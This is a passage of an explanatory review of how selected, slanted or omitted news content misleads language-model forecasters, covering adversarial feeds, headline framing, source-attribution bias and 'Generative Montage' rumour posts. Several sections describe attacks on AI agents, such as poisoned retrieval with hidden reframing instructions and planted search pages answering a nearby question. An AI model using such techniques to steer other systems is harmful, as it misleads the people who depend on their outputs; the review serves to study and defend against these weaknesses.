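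Crowding out affects only one search at a time. Five articles about the tram's opening date can fill the results for "tram opening date" but will have little effect on the results for "tram brake delivery". Murphy's forecaster searches repeatedly, so keeping the failed trial out of its results would take more text, aimed at more queries, than it would for a system that searches once, like the one Wu and Saxena tested.

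### Posts read before a decision

Some agents read a feed ranked by someone else's software, rather than searching for material themselves, and then act. Usman tested how far the choice of posts can steer such an agent in *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults* (2026), which covers 2,785 runs. In each run, the agent read ten batches of five posts and chose to like, share or skip each post. It then answered a multiple-choice question, such as whether a chief executive should bring all staff back to the office, adopt a hybrid arrangement or let people work remotely. The model, its instructions and the question stayed the same, and only the selection and order of the posts changed.

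The small model Llama 3.2 3B recommended remote work in all 20 runs after reading a random mix of posts, but in only 10 when every post argued for the office. Google's Gemma 4 went from 8 runs to none. Two Qwen models nearly always chose the hybrid option whatever they read. The results also varied by topic. One-sided feeds raised Gemma's support for a universal basic income from 0% to 95% of runs, but never led it to recommend relaxing a company's access controls. Llama's support for relaxing them rose from 15% to 100%.

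These figures are rough because most are based on 20 runs. With the all-office feed, Llama still recommended remote work half the time in one experiment and 65% of the time in another.

The posts were also arguments written by language models, and nobody checked whether their claims were true. The one-sided posts came from a separate collection written to be persuasive, so the two kinds of feed differed in more than how many posts took each side. How the posts are written seems to matter. Anthropic's Claude wrote them in the main experiment, and when Gemma 4 wrote them instead, Llama recommended remote work in only one of 20 runs after reading the all-office feed. All four models tested were small. In a preliminary test, Usman found that a frontier model kept its original recommendation after the same kind of feed, so the effect may be much weaker in the strongest models.

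Multiple-choice answers can also hide changes in probability that matter in forecasting. If a model's probability for an option fell from 95% to 60%, the model would still pick that option and the experiment would record no effect. A much smaller fall, from 52% to 48%, would be recorded as a changed answer. The saturated Qwen results therefore don't show that those models' probabilities would have stayed the same.

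### What an accurate quotation leaves out

Much of the news about an undecided event consists of people saying what they expect to happen. An article can quote them word for word and still mislead, because readers rarely learn how many people the reporter asked.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, used real answers from a panel of leading American economists. On whether a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 38% agreed, 36% disagreed and the rest were uncertain. An article could accurately quote three panellists who agreed, and readers would probably conclude that economists in general agreed. Three panellists picked at random would all agree only about one time in 18.

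Quotations also go out of date. Suppose an engineer on the tram line says on 20 April that it will be ready by June, then changes her mind when the tram fails its trial on the 28th. An article published on 5 May that includes her first remark without the date quotes her accurately but misrepresents what she now thinks.

Shortening a quotation can be just as misleading. If she tells a reporter, "We could open in June, but I'd give it one chance in five," quoting only the first half is accurate but omits the probability, which a forecaster would most want.

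A quoted prediction such as "The line will open in June, says its chief engineer" makes two claims, one about what the engineer said and one about when the line will open. A recording can verify the first today, but the second is not yet true or false. A publisher unwilling to predict a June opening can still safely report that the engineer expects one.

How much a quoted prediction should move a forecast depends on whether the speaker would have said something different if the outcome were going to be different. A transport minister who announces that every project is on schedule, even when some are late, would say the same about a tram line whether or not it was going to open on time, so her announcement has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however senior she is. A safety inspector who approves about half of all tram lines, and is usually right, provides much better evidence.

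### How models weigh a named speaker

Language models give a lot of weight to a speaker's apparent expertise. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions and told them that a group of friends, experts or other language models had all given a certain answer. Each group's supposed answer was wrong about half the time. On reading-comprehension questions, which came with the relevant passage, the models followed nine wrong experts 36.5% of the time and nine wrong language models 16% of the time. Friends had about as much influence as language models.

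For one of the four models, Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj also measured the probability the model gave to each answer. When the group was wrong, nine experts moved the log-odds towards their answer by 7.97 nats on average, compared with 3.70 for nine language models and 2.31 for nine friends. A shift of 7.97 nats multiplies the odds by about 2,900, which would raise a probability of 0.01% to 22%. The probability can therefore change greatly while the model's answer stays the same. However, these are next-word probabilities in a quiz, and a forecast that the model reaches by reasoning may move much less.

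Deferring to nine experts who agree is often sensible, and nobody had told the models that the labels were uninformative. An article that quotes three agreeing experts looks much like the prompts in this experiment, but it may leave out some of the people who were asked, which the prompts did not do.

Even a single endorsement without reasons can have a large effect. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added a line to exam questions saying that a person thought the answer was, for example, B. They varied the person's seniority across four levels and tested 11 small and medium-sized models. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 54% of a set of medical questions right without help. A wrong suggestion from a first-year medical student lowered its accuracy by 2 percentage points, and the same suggestion from a board-certified physician lowered it by 36.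 The physician's wrong suggestions also made the model more confident in its answers.

The other models mostly followed the same pattern, with some oddities. Qwen 2.5 14B did better on algebra problems with a wrong hint than with no hint, perhaps because the extra line changed how it handled the question. But its gain was smaller when the hint came from a professor (11.4 points) than when it came from a high-school student (18.5 points).

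The prestige of a publication seems to matter less than the title of the person quoted. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) attached real and invented citations to true and false claims in about 220,000 prompts. Across seven models, adding a citation raised the rate of what the paper counts as hallucination, whether or not the cited work existed. The journal's standing and the author's apparent nationality made almost no difference. This fits Lu and Zhang's finding that a publisher's name barely changed a forecast. Someone slanting a story would therefore gain more by quoting a professor than by placing the story in a famous newspaper.

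An author's stated nationality did matter when models rated opinions. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model rated every statement once with no source and once with each of nine stated authors. Without a source, average agreement was above 90%. Crediting the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. It fell most in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, by about 6 points overall. On politics and international relations, that model's agreement fell by 24 points and Grok 2's by 14, while o3-mini's fell by less than 3.

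In one case, DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. The rating had partly shifted from assessing the statement to assessing whether the supposed author would make it.

This confusion is harmful in forecasting because a statement that goes against what its speaker would be expected to say is often the most informative kind. If a tram's manufacturer says the brakes will be late, that is stronger evidence than the same remark from a rival, because the manufacturer has a strong incentive to say otherwise. A model that marks down unexpected statements would give the manufacturer's remark less weight when it deserves more. However, Germani and Spitale measured agreement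 with opinions, so their results don't show how attribution affects the probability a model assigns to an event.

### Selected experts and perceived consensus

Koehler's experiments tested how people respond to selected experts when they also know how the whole group divides. About 400 people each read one of four economic statements, along with the exact percentages of an expert panel that agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Half of them also read two short comments, knowing that one came from an economist who agreed and the other from one who disagreed.

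The comments made little difference on the two statements that divided the panel, but on the other two they made the economists seem to agree much less than they actually did. For instance, 93% of the panel agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and only 2% disagreed. A comment from that 2% took up as much room on the screen as one from the 93%. People who saw comments like these were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

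Earlier experiments with film reviews found a similar but modest effect. People saw how many critics had liked, disliked or been lukewarm about a film and estimated its overall score out of 100. In one version, adding the best and worst reviews lowered the average estimate for well-liked films only from 90.0 to 88.4. But in another version, Koehler asked people how much the critics had agreed in general. People who had seen the extreme reviews rated agreement much lower than people who had seen only the counts did. People who had seen two typical reviews of each film, which were much alike, rated it higher.

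That last result is the closest to one-sided quotation. Two similar opinions made a group seem more united, even though everyone had the full count. Most readers of an article that quotes three agreeing experts have no count, so the effect on them could well be larger. Koehler suggests several possible explanations, including that people neglect selection, as Enke found with numbers, but the experiments were not designed to distinguish between them.

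Quoting both sides equally therefore doesn't guarantee a fair picture, but telling readers where most experts stand seems to help. Northwestern University's *the dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes experiments in which people gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement that emphasised the consensus among experts. When an article quotes only two or three experts, a forecaster could search for a survey of the field, though such surveys will rarely exist for local questions such as the tram's opening date.

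## Headlines, wording and emphasis

An article can contain every relevant fact and quote people fairly, yet lead readers to a bad forecast through its wording or what it puts first. Researchers call this framing and distinguish two kinds.

Equivalence framing gives the same information in different words. "Seven of the country's last ten tram lines opened late" and "Three of the country's last ten tram lines opened on time" describe the same record. Someone forecasting whether the new line will open before 1 July should give the same probability after reading either sentence, and if the two probabilities differ, at least one is wrong. This doesn't hold when the choice of words is itself evidence. If a reporter counts the late lines only when she expects another delay, her wording has its own likelihood ratio, as does a publisher's choice of reports.

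Emphasis framing makes some true facts more prominent than others. Suppose a headline reads "Twelve government legislators to vote against the budget", and the ninth paragraph adds that the government holds 180 of the 300 seats. If everyone else votes with their party, the budget will still pass by 168 votes to 132. The headline leaves out the seat totals, so a forecaster who reads only the headline may expect a close vote. This is emphasis rather than omission because the article does include the totals.

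In *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning*, Carcioppolo, Lun and colleagues used a real news story and wrote a more accurate headline for comparison. The story announced that researchers had, for the first time, eliminated HIV from the genomes of living animals. The more accurate headline said that the researchers had eliminated HIV in 30% of test mice.

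Two people who read only different headlines for the same article have different information, so they may reasonably make different forecasts. Emphasis causes a clear error only when both have read the whole article and still disagree because they saw different parts of it first.

It is hard to reword a claim without changing its meaning. De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, asked a model to reword 191,817 claims in five styles while keeping what they asserted. A second model rejected about 8% of the rewordings because they changed it. Some that passed also seem to add something, as when "according to a widely recognized authority" is put before a singer's birthplace, which adds a claim about who believes it. When people judged a sample of the claims, the style affected how often they accepted false ones (p = 0.038) but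 had no reliable effect on true ones (p = 0.23). That is mildly reassuring about true material, though accepting a fact is a different task from deciding how far it should move a forecast.

### Headlines and severity ratings

*Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) is the most direct test of headline framing on recent models. Zhou and Zhang wrote five headlines for each of 30 real and 30 invented events: a plain one, one with a negative verb, one with emotional wording and an approximate number, one with positive wording, and one that restated the plain headline in the passive. Four Chinese models (from the DeepSeek, MiMo, Dots and LongCat families) then rated how severe each event was and how misleading each headline was on five-point scales.

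The emotional headline raised severity ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points compared with the plain one, depending on the model. The positive headline lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52 points. Results were similar for real and invented events, which suggests that the models weren't simply recalling the real ones.

When Zhou and Zhang gave the models the article along with the headline, the severity bias fell by 80% for Dots, 75% for DeepSeek, 64% for LongCat and 54% for MiMo. If those percentages apply to the emotional headlines, a bias of roughly 0.16 to 0.35 points remained. This remainder is small, but it is the hardest part of the bias to justify, because the models had the same article whichever headline came with it.

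The models also rated the negative and emotional headlines as the most misleading, so they seem to have detected a problem with the same wording that raised their severity ratings. They rated the positive headlines as less misleading, though still more misleading than the plain ones. A forecaster that discounts headlines for sounding manipulative may therefore miss cheerful slant more often than alarming slant, and a publisher who wants the tram to look punctual will use cheerful slant.

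Real headlines are probably milder than those in the experiment. Zhou and Zhang found 29 naturally occurring pairs of plain and manipulative headlines, and the manipulative ones raised severity by only 0.19 to 0.54 points. They also sorted 63,926 Chinese headlines from January to September 2026 by how strongly they were framed. The two strongest levels, which cover suspense, threat and several devices at once, made up 6.8% of headlines at the state news agency Xinhua and 17.2% at the news site Jingchu Net. Their share was 25.2% in health news and 7.3% in finance, so questions about outbreaks may be more exposed than questions about interest rates.

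The severity figures don't measure effects on forecasts, because the models gave ratings rather than probabilities. A model that rates a brake failure as more severe might lower its forecast for the tram, or might leave it unchanged because it already had the date of the next trial. The emotional headlines changed the tone and the number together, so their effects can't be separated. Zhou and Zhang also give no confidence intervals that allow for differences between events, and they warn that a fuller analysis could widen or narrow the range across models.

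### How people respond to slanted headlines

People make a similar mistake with some kinds of article. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) gave students articles in which only the headline varied. One article reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2% in the past year after falling by 10% over a decade, and its headline mentioned either the rise or the decline. Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* reports that 51 students took part, and that those who saw the misleading headlines on factual articles scored 46% on a surprise quiz about them, against 58% for the others.

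The headlines affected the students' memories more than their predictions. In a New Yorker article that 5election reposted as *How Headlines Change the Way We Think* (2015), Maria Konnikova writes that the students expected burglaries to fall the next year whichever headline they had seen. With opinion pieces, headlines affected predictions but had no measurable effect on memory. One piece set a citizen's worries about genetically modified food against a scientist's reassurance, with a headline that favored one side. Students who saw the headline favoring the citizen's view predicted much higher public-health costs than the article justified.

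The headline probably had more influence in the opinion piece because the two opinions left the question open, whereas the burglary figures settled the matter. Much of what forecasters read about pending events resembles the opinion piece, with one official who expects the tram in June and another who doubts it. Some of the students' shift may have been reasonable, since an editor's choice of which side to put in the headline can be weak evidence about which side is stronger. But the study was small, and its readers were students at one Australian university.

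Reading the whole article helps people too, but only partly. Carcioppolo and colleagues showed 1,674 people either a headline alone or a headline with its article. Among those who read the article, people given an exaggerated headline scored 0.17 points lower on comprehension, on a scale from 0 to 3, than people given an accurate one. An earlier experiment with 629 people found a gap in recognition of what the article said, but not in comprehension. The headline did not change how much at risk people felt in either experiment, and that was the closest either came to asking for a forecast.

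Munger, Luca and colleagues (2020), in *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust, and Learning*, found even less. Everyone in the main comparison read the same neutral article about American jobs figures. Some saw a plain headline saying that Trump's economic policies were or weren't working. Others saw the same verdict with a taunt added, such as that Democrats wouldn't like the news. The taunt had no detectable effect on how people felt about the parties, what they remembered or how much they trusted the media. This was true of both samples, 1,608 people from an online work site and 1,303 who had clicked on a Facebook advertisement.

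This null result doesn't show that people's forecasts resist manipulative headlines, though Zhou and Zhang cite it as a sign that people resist such headlines better than many fear. Munger and colleagues never asked participants what would happen to the economy, and Ecker's students made worse predictions about opinion pieces without remembering them any less well. Munger and colleagues also compared two headlines that reach the same conclusion in different tones, whereas a test of emphasis would compare headlines that highlight different facts. When the survey asked the Facebook group to click through to the article, 31% dropped out, which may have removed the people most susceptible to clickbait.

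Headlines with a more specific message have changed people's views. In *Misleading Polls in the Media*, Graham, Hillygus and Trexler (2024) ran two preregistered experiments on headlines that misrepresent opinion polls to make the American public look incompetent. The headlines lowered readers' opinion of the public's fitness for democratic citizenship. Together, the human studies suggest that a headline affects beliefs about its own subject much more than broader attitudes. Forecasting questions are usually about the headline's own subject.

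### Tone mistaken for evidence

Slant in the body of a text can still affect a model that reads all of it. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built the RAGuard dataset to test how models handle misleading text that people had written for their own reasons. It pairs 2,648 true or false claims by American presidential candidates with 16,331 Reddit posts. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already ruled on each claim, and the models had to reach the same verdict.

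All eight models did worse when they retrieved Reddit posts than when they answered from memory. With five posts, the reasoning model o4-mini lost less than 1 percentage point, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 74.5% to 68.6%, and DeepSeek R1 fell from 70.0% to 57.8%. These models are now old, and Reddit is an unusually poor place to check a politician's figures. Nearly three-quarters of the posts were irrelevant to the claim they accompanied. Alur and colleagues found that search helped their forecasting system considerably, so this result doesn't mean that search hurts forecasting in general.

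When the models saw only posts labelled misleading, their accuracy fell to between 27% and 46%, worse than tossing a coin. Much of that drop comes from how Zeng and colleagues chose the posts. They showed GPT-4 each post with its claim and labelled the post misleading if GPT-4 then gave the wrong verdict. Posts chosen this way will lower the accuracy of almost any reader who gives them some weight. Other models agreed fairly well with GPT-4's labels, so the effect was not just a quirk of GPT-4, but the accuracy figures are little guide to how often a model would meet such posts in practice.

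Zeng and colleagues therefore also tested people. Two experts and two people with little knowledge of politics judged 64 claims, first from memory and then with a post. The posts helped the non-experts and made little difference to the experts, while the models did worse with the posts. Four people are too few to establish much. The participants also got a clearer warning than the models did. They were told that a post might be supporting, misleading or irrelevant, whereas the models were told only that the context was not always relevant or correct.

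Zeng and colleagues found that models often treated rhetorical tone as factual support. In one case a Reddit user asked, "Is it normal to be taxed this much?", and a model took the complaint as confirmation that taxes had risen, though the user may have been paying the same rate for years. Models also relied on matching details, for example by treating a post about a $300 million cost as support for a claim about $300 billion. Zeng and colleagues give examples of these errors but no count, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy came from tone.

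A forecaster could make the same mistake with the tram. A passenger who writes "Are we ever going to see this tram?" is expressing impatience, and people probably wrote similar posts about lines that opened on time, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Twenty such posts would add very little evidence, but a model that treats each one as a report of trouble would lower its forecast twenty times.

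RAGuard mixes true and false material, although Zeng and colleagues say that its misleading posts rarely contain explicit falsehoods. One of their example posts misstates how California's job growth compared with the national average, and it misled every system they showed it to. A second post is partly true. It complains about unemployment but concedes that official reports show jobs being added, and GPT-4o and Mistral recognized the concession despite the gloomy tone. A third contains accurate job figures for 2024, which a model wrongly applied to a claim about the 2000s. Only the second and third resemble slanted evidence. Zeng and colleagues don't report how many posts fall into each group, so the accuracy figures can't be used to estimate the effect of true material alone.

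### Reframing inside the system

Slant can come from the forecasting system as well as from whoever wrote the text, as when the system summarizes carelessly. Choi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Choice*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, studied an extreme version in which someone had tampered with the system. People and AI agents made decisions in an artificial setting with known right answers, using a retrieval system that was either neutral or manipulated. The manipulated one drew on poisoned sources and had hidden instructions to reframe whatever it retrieved.

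According to *The Illusion of Choice*, manipulation lowered people's accuracy by up to 50 percentage points and agents' by up to 28. After seeing new evidence, 93% of agents changed a wrong decision, compared with 40% of people. In the RAGuard comparison, by contrast, people coped better than models, but the two tasks are too different to say which result is typical.

The experiment always combined poisoned sources with reframing, so it can't show how much damage reframing would do on its own. An outside publisher couldn't add the hidden instructions, because that requires control of the system, and can only hope that an honest summariser will repeat the slant.

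The agents' suspicions were not very reliable either. When there was no manipulation, they still reported it 48% of the time, compared with 30% for people. A forecaster that distrusted honest evidence so often would lose much of the benefit of searching.

Summaries can shift the emphasis without any tampering. UC San Diego's *How much does chatbot bias influence users?* describes a study in which 70 people read either original product reviews or language-model summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The researchers deliberately chose summaries that drastically changed the framing, for example from negative to positive, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of a typical summary.

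### Forecasting systems that rely on headlines and snippets

Zhou and Zhang's result with the article body suggests that a system's exposure to slant depends largely on how much of each article it reads before it decides anything. The most exposed design gives the model only headlines. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) describes an early pipeline in which a model reads a list of newspaper headlines and extracts whatever is relevant to the question. The forecast therefore can't take account of details that appear only in the article body, such as the denominator for a statistic.

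More recent agents work like Murphy's, seeing headlines and snippets first and then choosing which articles to open. Snippets in *AlphaBet* (2026) are about 280 characters, or roughly two sentences, and *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) also separates searching from reading. If an agent sees ten results and opens two, the article body corrects the impression left by only two of the headlines, and the agent forecasts with the other eight uncorrected.

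Filters can also remove an article whose important fact comes late. To save money, the relevance filter in Halawi and colleagues' *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) has a cheap model score each article from only its title and first 250 words. Halawi and colleagues had considered using the title alone but noted that it could mislead the model. In a test on 169 articles, the cheaper method kept 73% of those that a stronger model had rated relevant from the full text. It missed the rest partly because the model was weaker and presumably also because some articles get to the point late. The filter could easily miss a report on a council meeting that opens with parking fees and ends with the delay to the tram's brakes. Lu and Zhang's relevance prompt instructs the model to judge an article's content and ignore its title, which is sensible but can't help with paragraphs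 the model doesn't receive.

Some systems also count headlines. The pipeline in *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) removes repeated versions of a story but records how many outlets carried the same headline, and later uses that number as a weight. If 30 outlets reprint an agency story under its original headline, the headline's slant gains weight even though the reprints contain no new evidence. However, the pipeline keeps at least one sentence from every article's body, so the model never has to rely on a headline alone.

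The effect of a headline is harder to judge in systems that forecast from summaries. One prompt in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives the model a ranked list of source summaries, with a note that the first source deserves the most weight. A good summary would undo the headline's emphasis by moving the 180 seats up from the ninth paragraph, but a poor one would repeat the headline and leave the seats out.

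*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found that hiding headlines from AI trading agents barely changed how often they sold after bad news. The agents sold 31.4% of the stocks they held after a bad headline when they could see the headlines, and 31.2% when they couldn't. The wording may have made little difference because the agents' prompt still included a score that added up the tone of each stock's recent headlines.

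## Omitted context and implied connections

A careful reader can still find an important fact in an article's ninth paragraph, but if the article omits it, readers fill the gap with their own assumptions, usually without noticing. Those assumptions can move a forecast as much as anything in the article.

An article can omit the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen. Suppose an article reports that a tram builder laid the tracks early, and suppose such news is three times as common for lines that go on to open on time as for lines that don't. If three of the last ten lines opened on time, a reader who knows that record moves from odds of 3:7 to 9:7, which raises the forecast from 30% to 56%. A reader who doesn't know the record and starts from 50% ends at 75%. Each new report adds the same amount to both readers' log-odds, so these stay 0.85 nats apart until the second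 reader learns the record.

Language models seem prone to this error even when they could recall the record. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that models forecasting with news tended to give recent reports more weight than historical trends they had learned in training. In one example, a model answered yes to a question about the S&P 500 share index after reading snippets from the previous few days about "record highs".

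An article can also omit a later development, sometimes because it hadn't happened yet. Suppose a committee approves a bill on 3 March and the sponsor withdraws it on the 17th. A reader who searches in May and finds only the first report will probably assume the bill is still pending. That assumption is often reasonable, since most news is never reversed. But if a bill that clears committee in March usually reaches a full vote by May, the lack of newer reports should make the reader doubt that it is still pending.

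Finding the whole sequence of reports may not be enough. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) gave models either the latest news update on a question or every update in order. The full sequence brought no consistent improvement. When given it, two small models (7 and 8 billion parameters) often agreed less with human forecasters about which way to move the forecast. Stronger models may handle dates better, but a system that only lists articles in order can still give a March approval as much weight as the withdrawal that cancelled it.

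The third omission is a condition attached to a statement. Suppose an opposition leader says that her party will vote for the bill if the government accepts an amendment on pensions. There is a 40% chance that the government accepts it. The bill has a 90% chance of passing with the amendment and a 5% chance without it. The forecast should be

0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39.

If an article reports that the opposition is ready to back a bill but omits the condition on its support, a reader will assume the support is unconditional and forecast a 90% chance that the bill passes. Readers can also ignore words like "likely". *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* describes a model that switched from a correct forecast to a wrong one after reading headlines that tariffs were "likely" to rise to 150%.

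Models also have trouble detecting what a text leaves out. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested open vision-language models on news previews that omitted context from the full story. The models often failed to compare the preview with the story. *RCMN* (2026) found that models could often infer how readers would interpret a misleading message and what its author intended. They were much less reliable at identifying how the message misled, particularly when the answer depended on omitted information.

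### Generative Montage

Sometimes the omitted context is the connection between two facts. Film editors have long known that viewers connect shots placed side by side and read different emotions into the same neutral face depending on the images around it. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to social-media posts and called the method Generative Montage. Hu and colleagues extended the work in the November 2026 paper that includes the Charlie Hebdo case described earlier.

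The study took 4,950 items that it treated as true and 1,090 rumours from Twitter conversations about six news events from 2014 and 2015. For each rumour, GPT-4.1-mini selected true items, rewrote them as a short series of posts and arranged the posts so that the rumour seemed likely. The posts could not present the rumour as an established fact, so a reader who came to believe it had to infer the connection.

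Another model then read the posts without seeing the rumour they promoted. It gave its account of what had happened and its confidence in that account. It saw the rumour only afterwards, and then judged whether the posts supported it. Fourteen models did this, with five separate runs for each rumour.

Twelve of the fourteen models accepted the rumour in more than 65% of runs. The acceptance rate averaged 74.4% for the eight proprietary models and 70.3% for the six open ones. The table gives the rates for two families of proprietary models, overall and for two of the events.

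| Model | All six events | Charlie Hebdo attack | Putin's disappearance from view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 85.5% | 81.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7% | 79.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.9% | 77.1% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.5% | 94.8% | 86.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 76.7% | 76.9% | 74.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.4% | 52.6% | 16.7% |

Larger models in the GPT-4.1 family accepted fewer rumours, as did each new version of Claude Haiku. Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, was the newest of the fourteen models and accepted the fewest. The best models of late 2026 are far stronger than any of these, so the averages probably overstate how easily this method would mislead a current forecaster. Still, 42% is a high rate for claims that no single post established.

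The posts caused most of the acceptance. Hu and colleagues also asked three small models about 158 of the rumours without showing them any posts. The models accepted between 6% and 20% of these rumours when relying on general knowledge, compared with between 57% and 89% when they saw the posts.

Many models were also confident before they saw the rumour. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, at least half of all runs began with the model giving its own first account of events a confidence of 0.8 or more and ended with it accepting the rumour. However, that confidence applied to the model's own account, which may have differed from the rumour, and the model did not give its verdict on the rumour as a probability.

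### Thirteen people in a café

One rumour about the 2014 siege of a Sydney café was that 13 hostages were inside. The six posts promoting it described police surrounding the café, people visible through the windows and a count of 13 people, but none gave the number of hostages. A model that read the posts accepted the rumour, explaining that "Multiple sources indicate 13 hostages". It had reported a confidence of 0.88 in its first account. Hu and colleagues list the rumour as false.

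The rumour follows from the posts only if all 13 people were hostages and there were no other hostages. The count could have included people who weren't hostages, or missed hostages who couldn't be seen from the street. A reader could reasonably treat the count as evidence for 13 hostages, and perhaps even take 13 as the best single guess, but the model was wrong to treat that guess as something the sources had reported.

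The phrase "multiple sources" is also a mistake, because a single system wrote all the posts under different names to promote the same rumour. Even if six honest witnesses had written them, only a witness who had counted the hostages could have confirmed the number.

Asking more models to read the same posts didn't solve the problem. In the Sydney example, three of five runs accepted the rumour, so it passed a majority vote. A separate judge model, which saw the posts and all five reports, accepted it too. Across the groups of models tested, 59.6% to 75.0% of rumours passed a majority vote and 57.7% to 69.5% passed the judge.

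The vote had little chance of helping because all five runs read the same posts. The judge was also a weak check. It was a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and that model had accepted 76.8% of the rumours when it read the posts itself. Unlike the supervisor agent in Bridgewater's forecasting system, the judge could reread the evidence but couldn't search for more. Rereading the same six posts could not settle the Sydney question, but a search for an official hostage count might have.

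### What the acceptance rates measure

A rumour is a claim that spreads before anyone has verified it, and it may turn out to be true. For *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016) had journalists follow the events and identify the posts that settled each rumour. Many rumours stayed unresolved long after they appeared. Hu and colleagues used this data.

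*All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018) gives the journalists' labels for an extended version of the data. For the six events, it lists 402 conversations about false rumours and 688 about unverified ones, a total of 1,090, so only 37% of the targets were labelled "false". For the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, 8 of 274 were. Labelling is also hard. When one of the paper's authors, who wasn't a journalist, labelled the five largest events, the labels matched the journalists' only 60% to 65% of the time.

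The acceptance rates therefore show how often models accept a claim without sufficient support, but can't show how often they accept a false one. Accepting a claim without sufficient support is still a serious error for a forecaster, which should give such a claim a middling probability even if it later proves true. But the amount of support varied between claims. One target claim was that the gunman in the 2014 Ottawa shooting was a convert to Islam, and one of the posts promoting it mentioned reports of a conversion. A model that accepted this claim had far less to infer than one that took 13 people to be 13 hostages.

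The study also seems to cover far fewer separate claims than 1,090, because that figure counts Twitter conversations, many of which repeat the same rumour. All 126 conversations about Putin's disappearance, for example, centre on one story. Ten of the fourteen published acceptance rates for that event are multiples of one-thirtieth, which is what six claims judged five times each would produce. The same reasoning gives about 158 claims across all six events, which matches the number of rumours that Hu and colleagues report after removing duplicates for their later experiments. The overall averages are still informative, but the differences between models on Putin's disappearance may be based on six claims.

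The truth of the posts is also less certain than it first appears. Counts in Kochkina and colleagues imply that 1,008 of the 4,950 source items came from rumours that journalists had confirmed. The other 3,942 were "non-rumours", which covers everything else in circulation. Journalists hadn't flagged these as doubtful, but that is a weaker guarantee than having checked them. GPT-4.1-mini then rewrote the items, and another copy checked the posts against the originals while also scoring how well they promoted the rumour. A human fact-checker with no interest in the rumour's success might have rejected some of the posts.

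### Selection, order and length

How often accurate fragments misled models depended on how the fragments were prepared. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, acceptance was 77.0% with the full procedure but only 26.8% when a single prompt selected and wrote the posts. Acceptance was 69.7% when Hu and colleagues removed the step that ordered the posts, and 63.5% when they removed the rounds of criticism and revision. Order therefore seems to have mattered less than the choice and wording of the posts, although each version also changed the prompts and the number of model calls. In a separate test, removing the most influential post from a feed weakened belief in the rumour, but adding that post to ordinary coverage had no consistent effect, which suggests its influence depended on the posts around it.

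On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, asking models to reason step by step raised acceptance from 67.8% to 70.9% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 74.9% to 81.7% for a model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1. *Lying with Truths* concludes that stronger reasoning makes models more susceptible, but this evidence is too weak to support that. If the event had 35 distinct rumours, as the published percentages suggest, the increases amount to about six and twelve extra acceptances out of 175. The larger GPT-4.1 models also accepted rumours less often than the smaller ones. A safer conclusion is that asking a small model to reason step by step doesn't make it check the link it has just supplied, and may instead lead it to produce a better argument for that link.

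GPT-4.1-mini accepted the Charlie Hebdo rumours more often after reading 11 to 15 posts than after reading fewer or more. Hu and colleagues suggest that short feeds contain too little to build a story from, while long ones start to include contradictions. Their feeds differed in content as well as length, so the experiment can't separate their effects. If contradictions do explain the lower acceptance after longer feeds, a forecaster should benefit from reading more about an event only when the extra material comes from a different source.

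Most of the rumours were about past events. The closest to a forecasting question was that journalists had been told to stay in Moscow because a major Kremlin announcement was pending. In the published example, the model rejected this rumour for lack of credible evidence, and only two of five runs accepted it. A forecaster asked whether an announcement would come that week could have said 20% or 60% without accepting or rejecting the rumour, so the experiment does not show how far such posts would have moved its forecast.

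### True answers to a nearby question

A reader can also go wrong by using a single true statement to answer a question it doesn't address. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, tested this on search agents, models that look things up over many steps before answering. They took 100 questions from each of four sets of difficult research questions. For each question, they wrote a closely related one with a different answer, then inserted pages answering the related question into the agent's search results.

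One question was how many new academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024. The correct answer was 123, but the added pages gave the 2023 figure, 108. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent, answered 108, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered 123.

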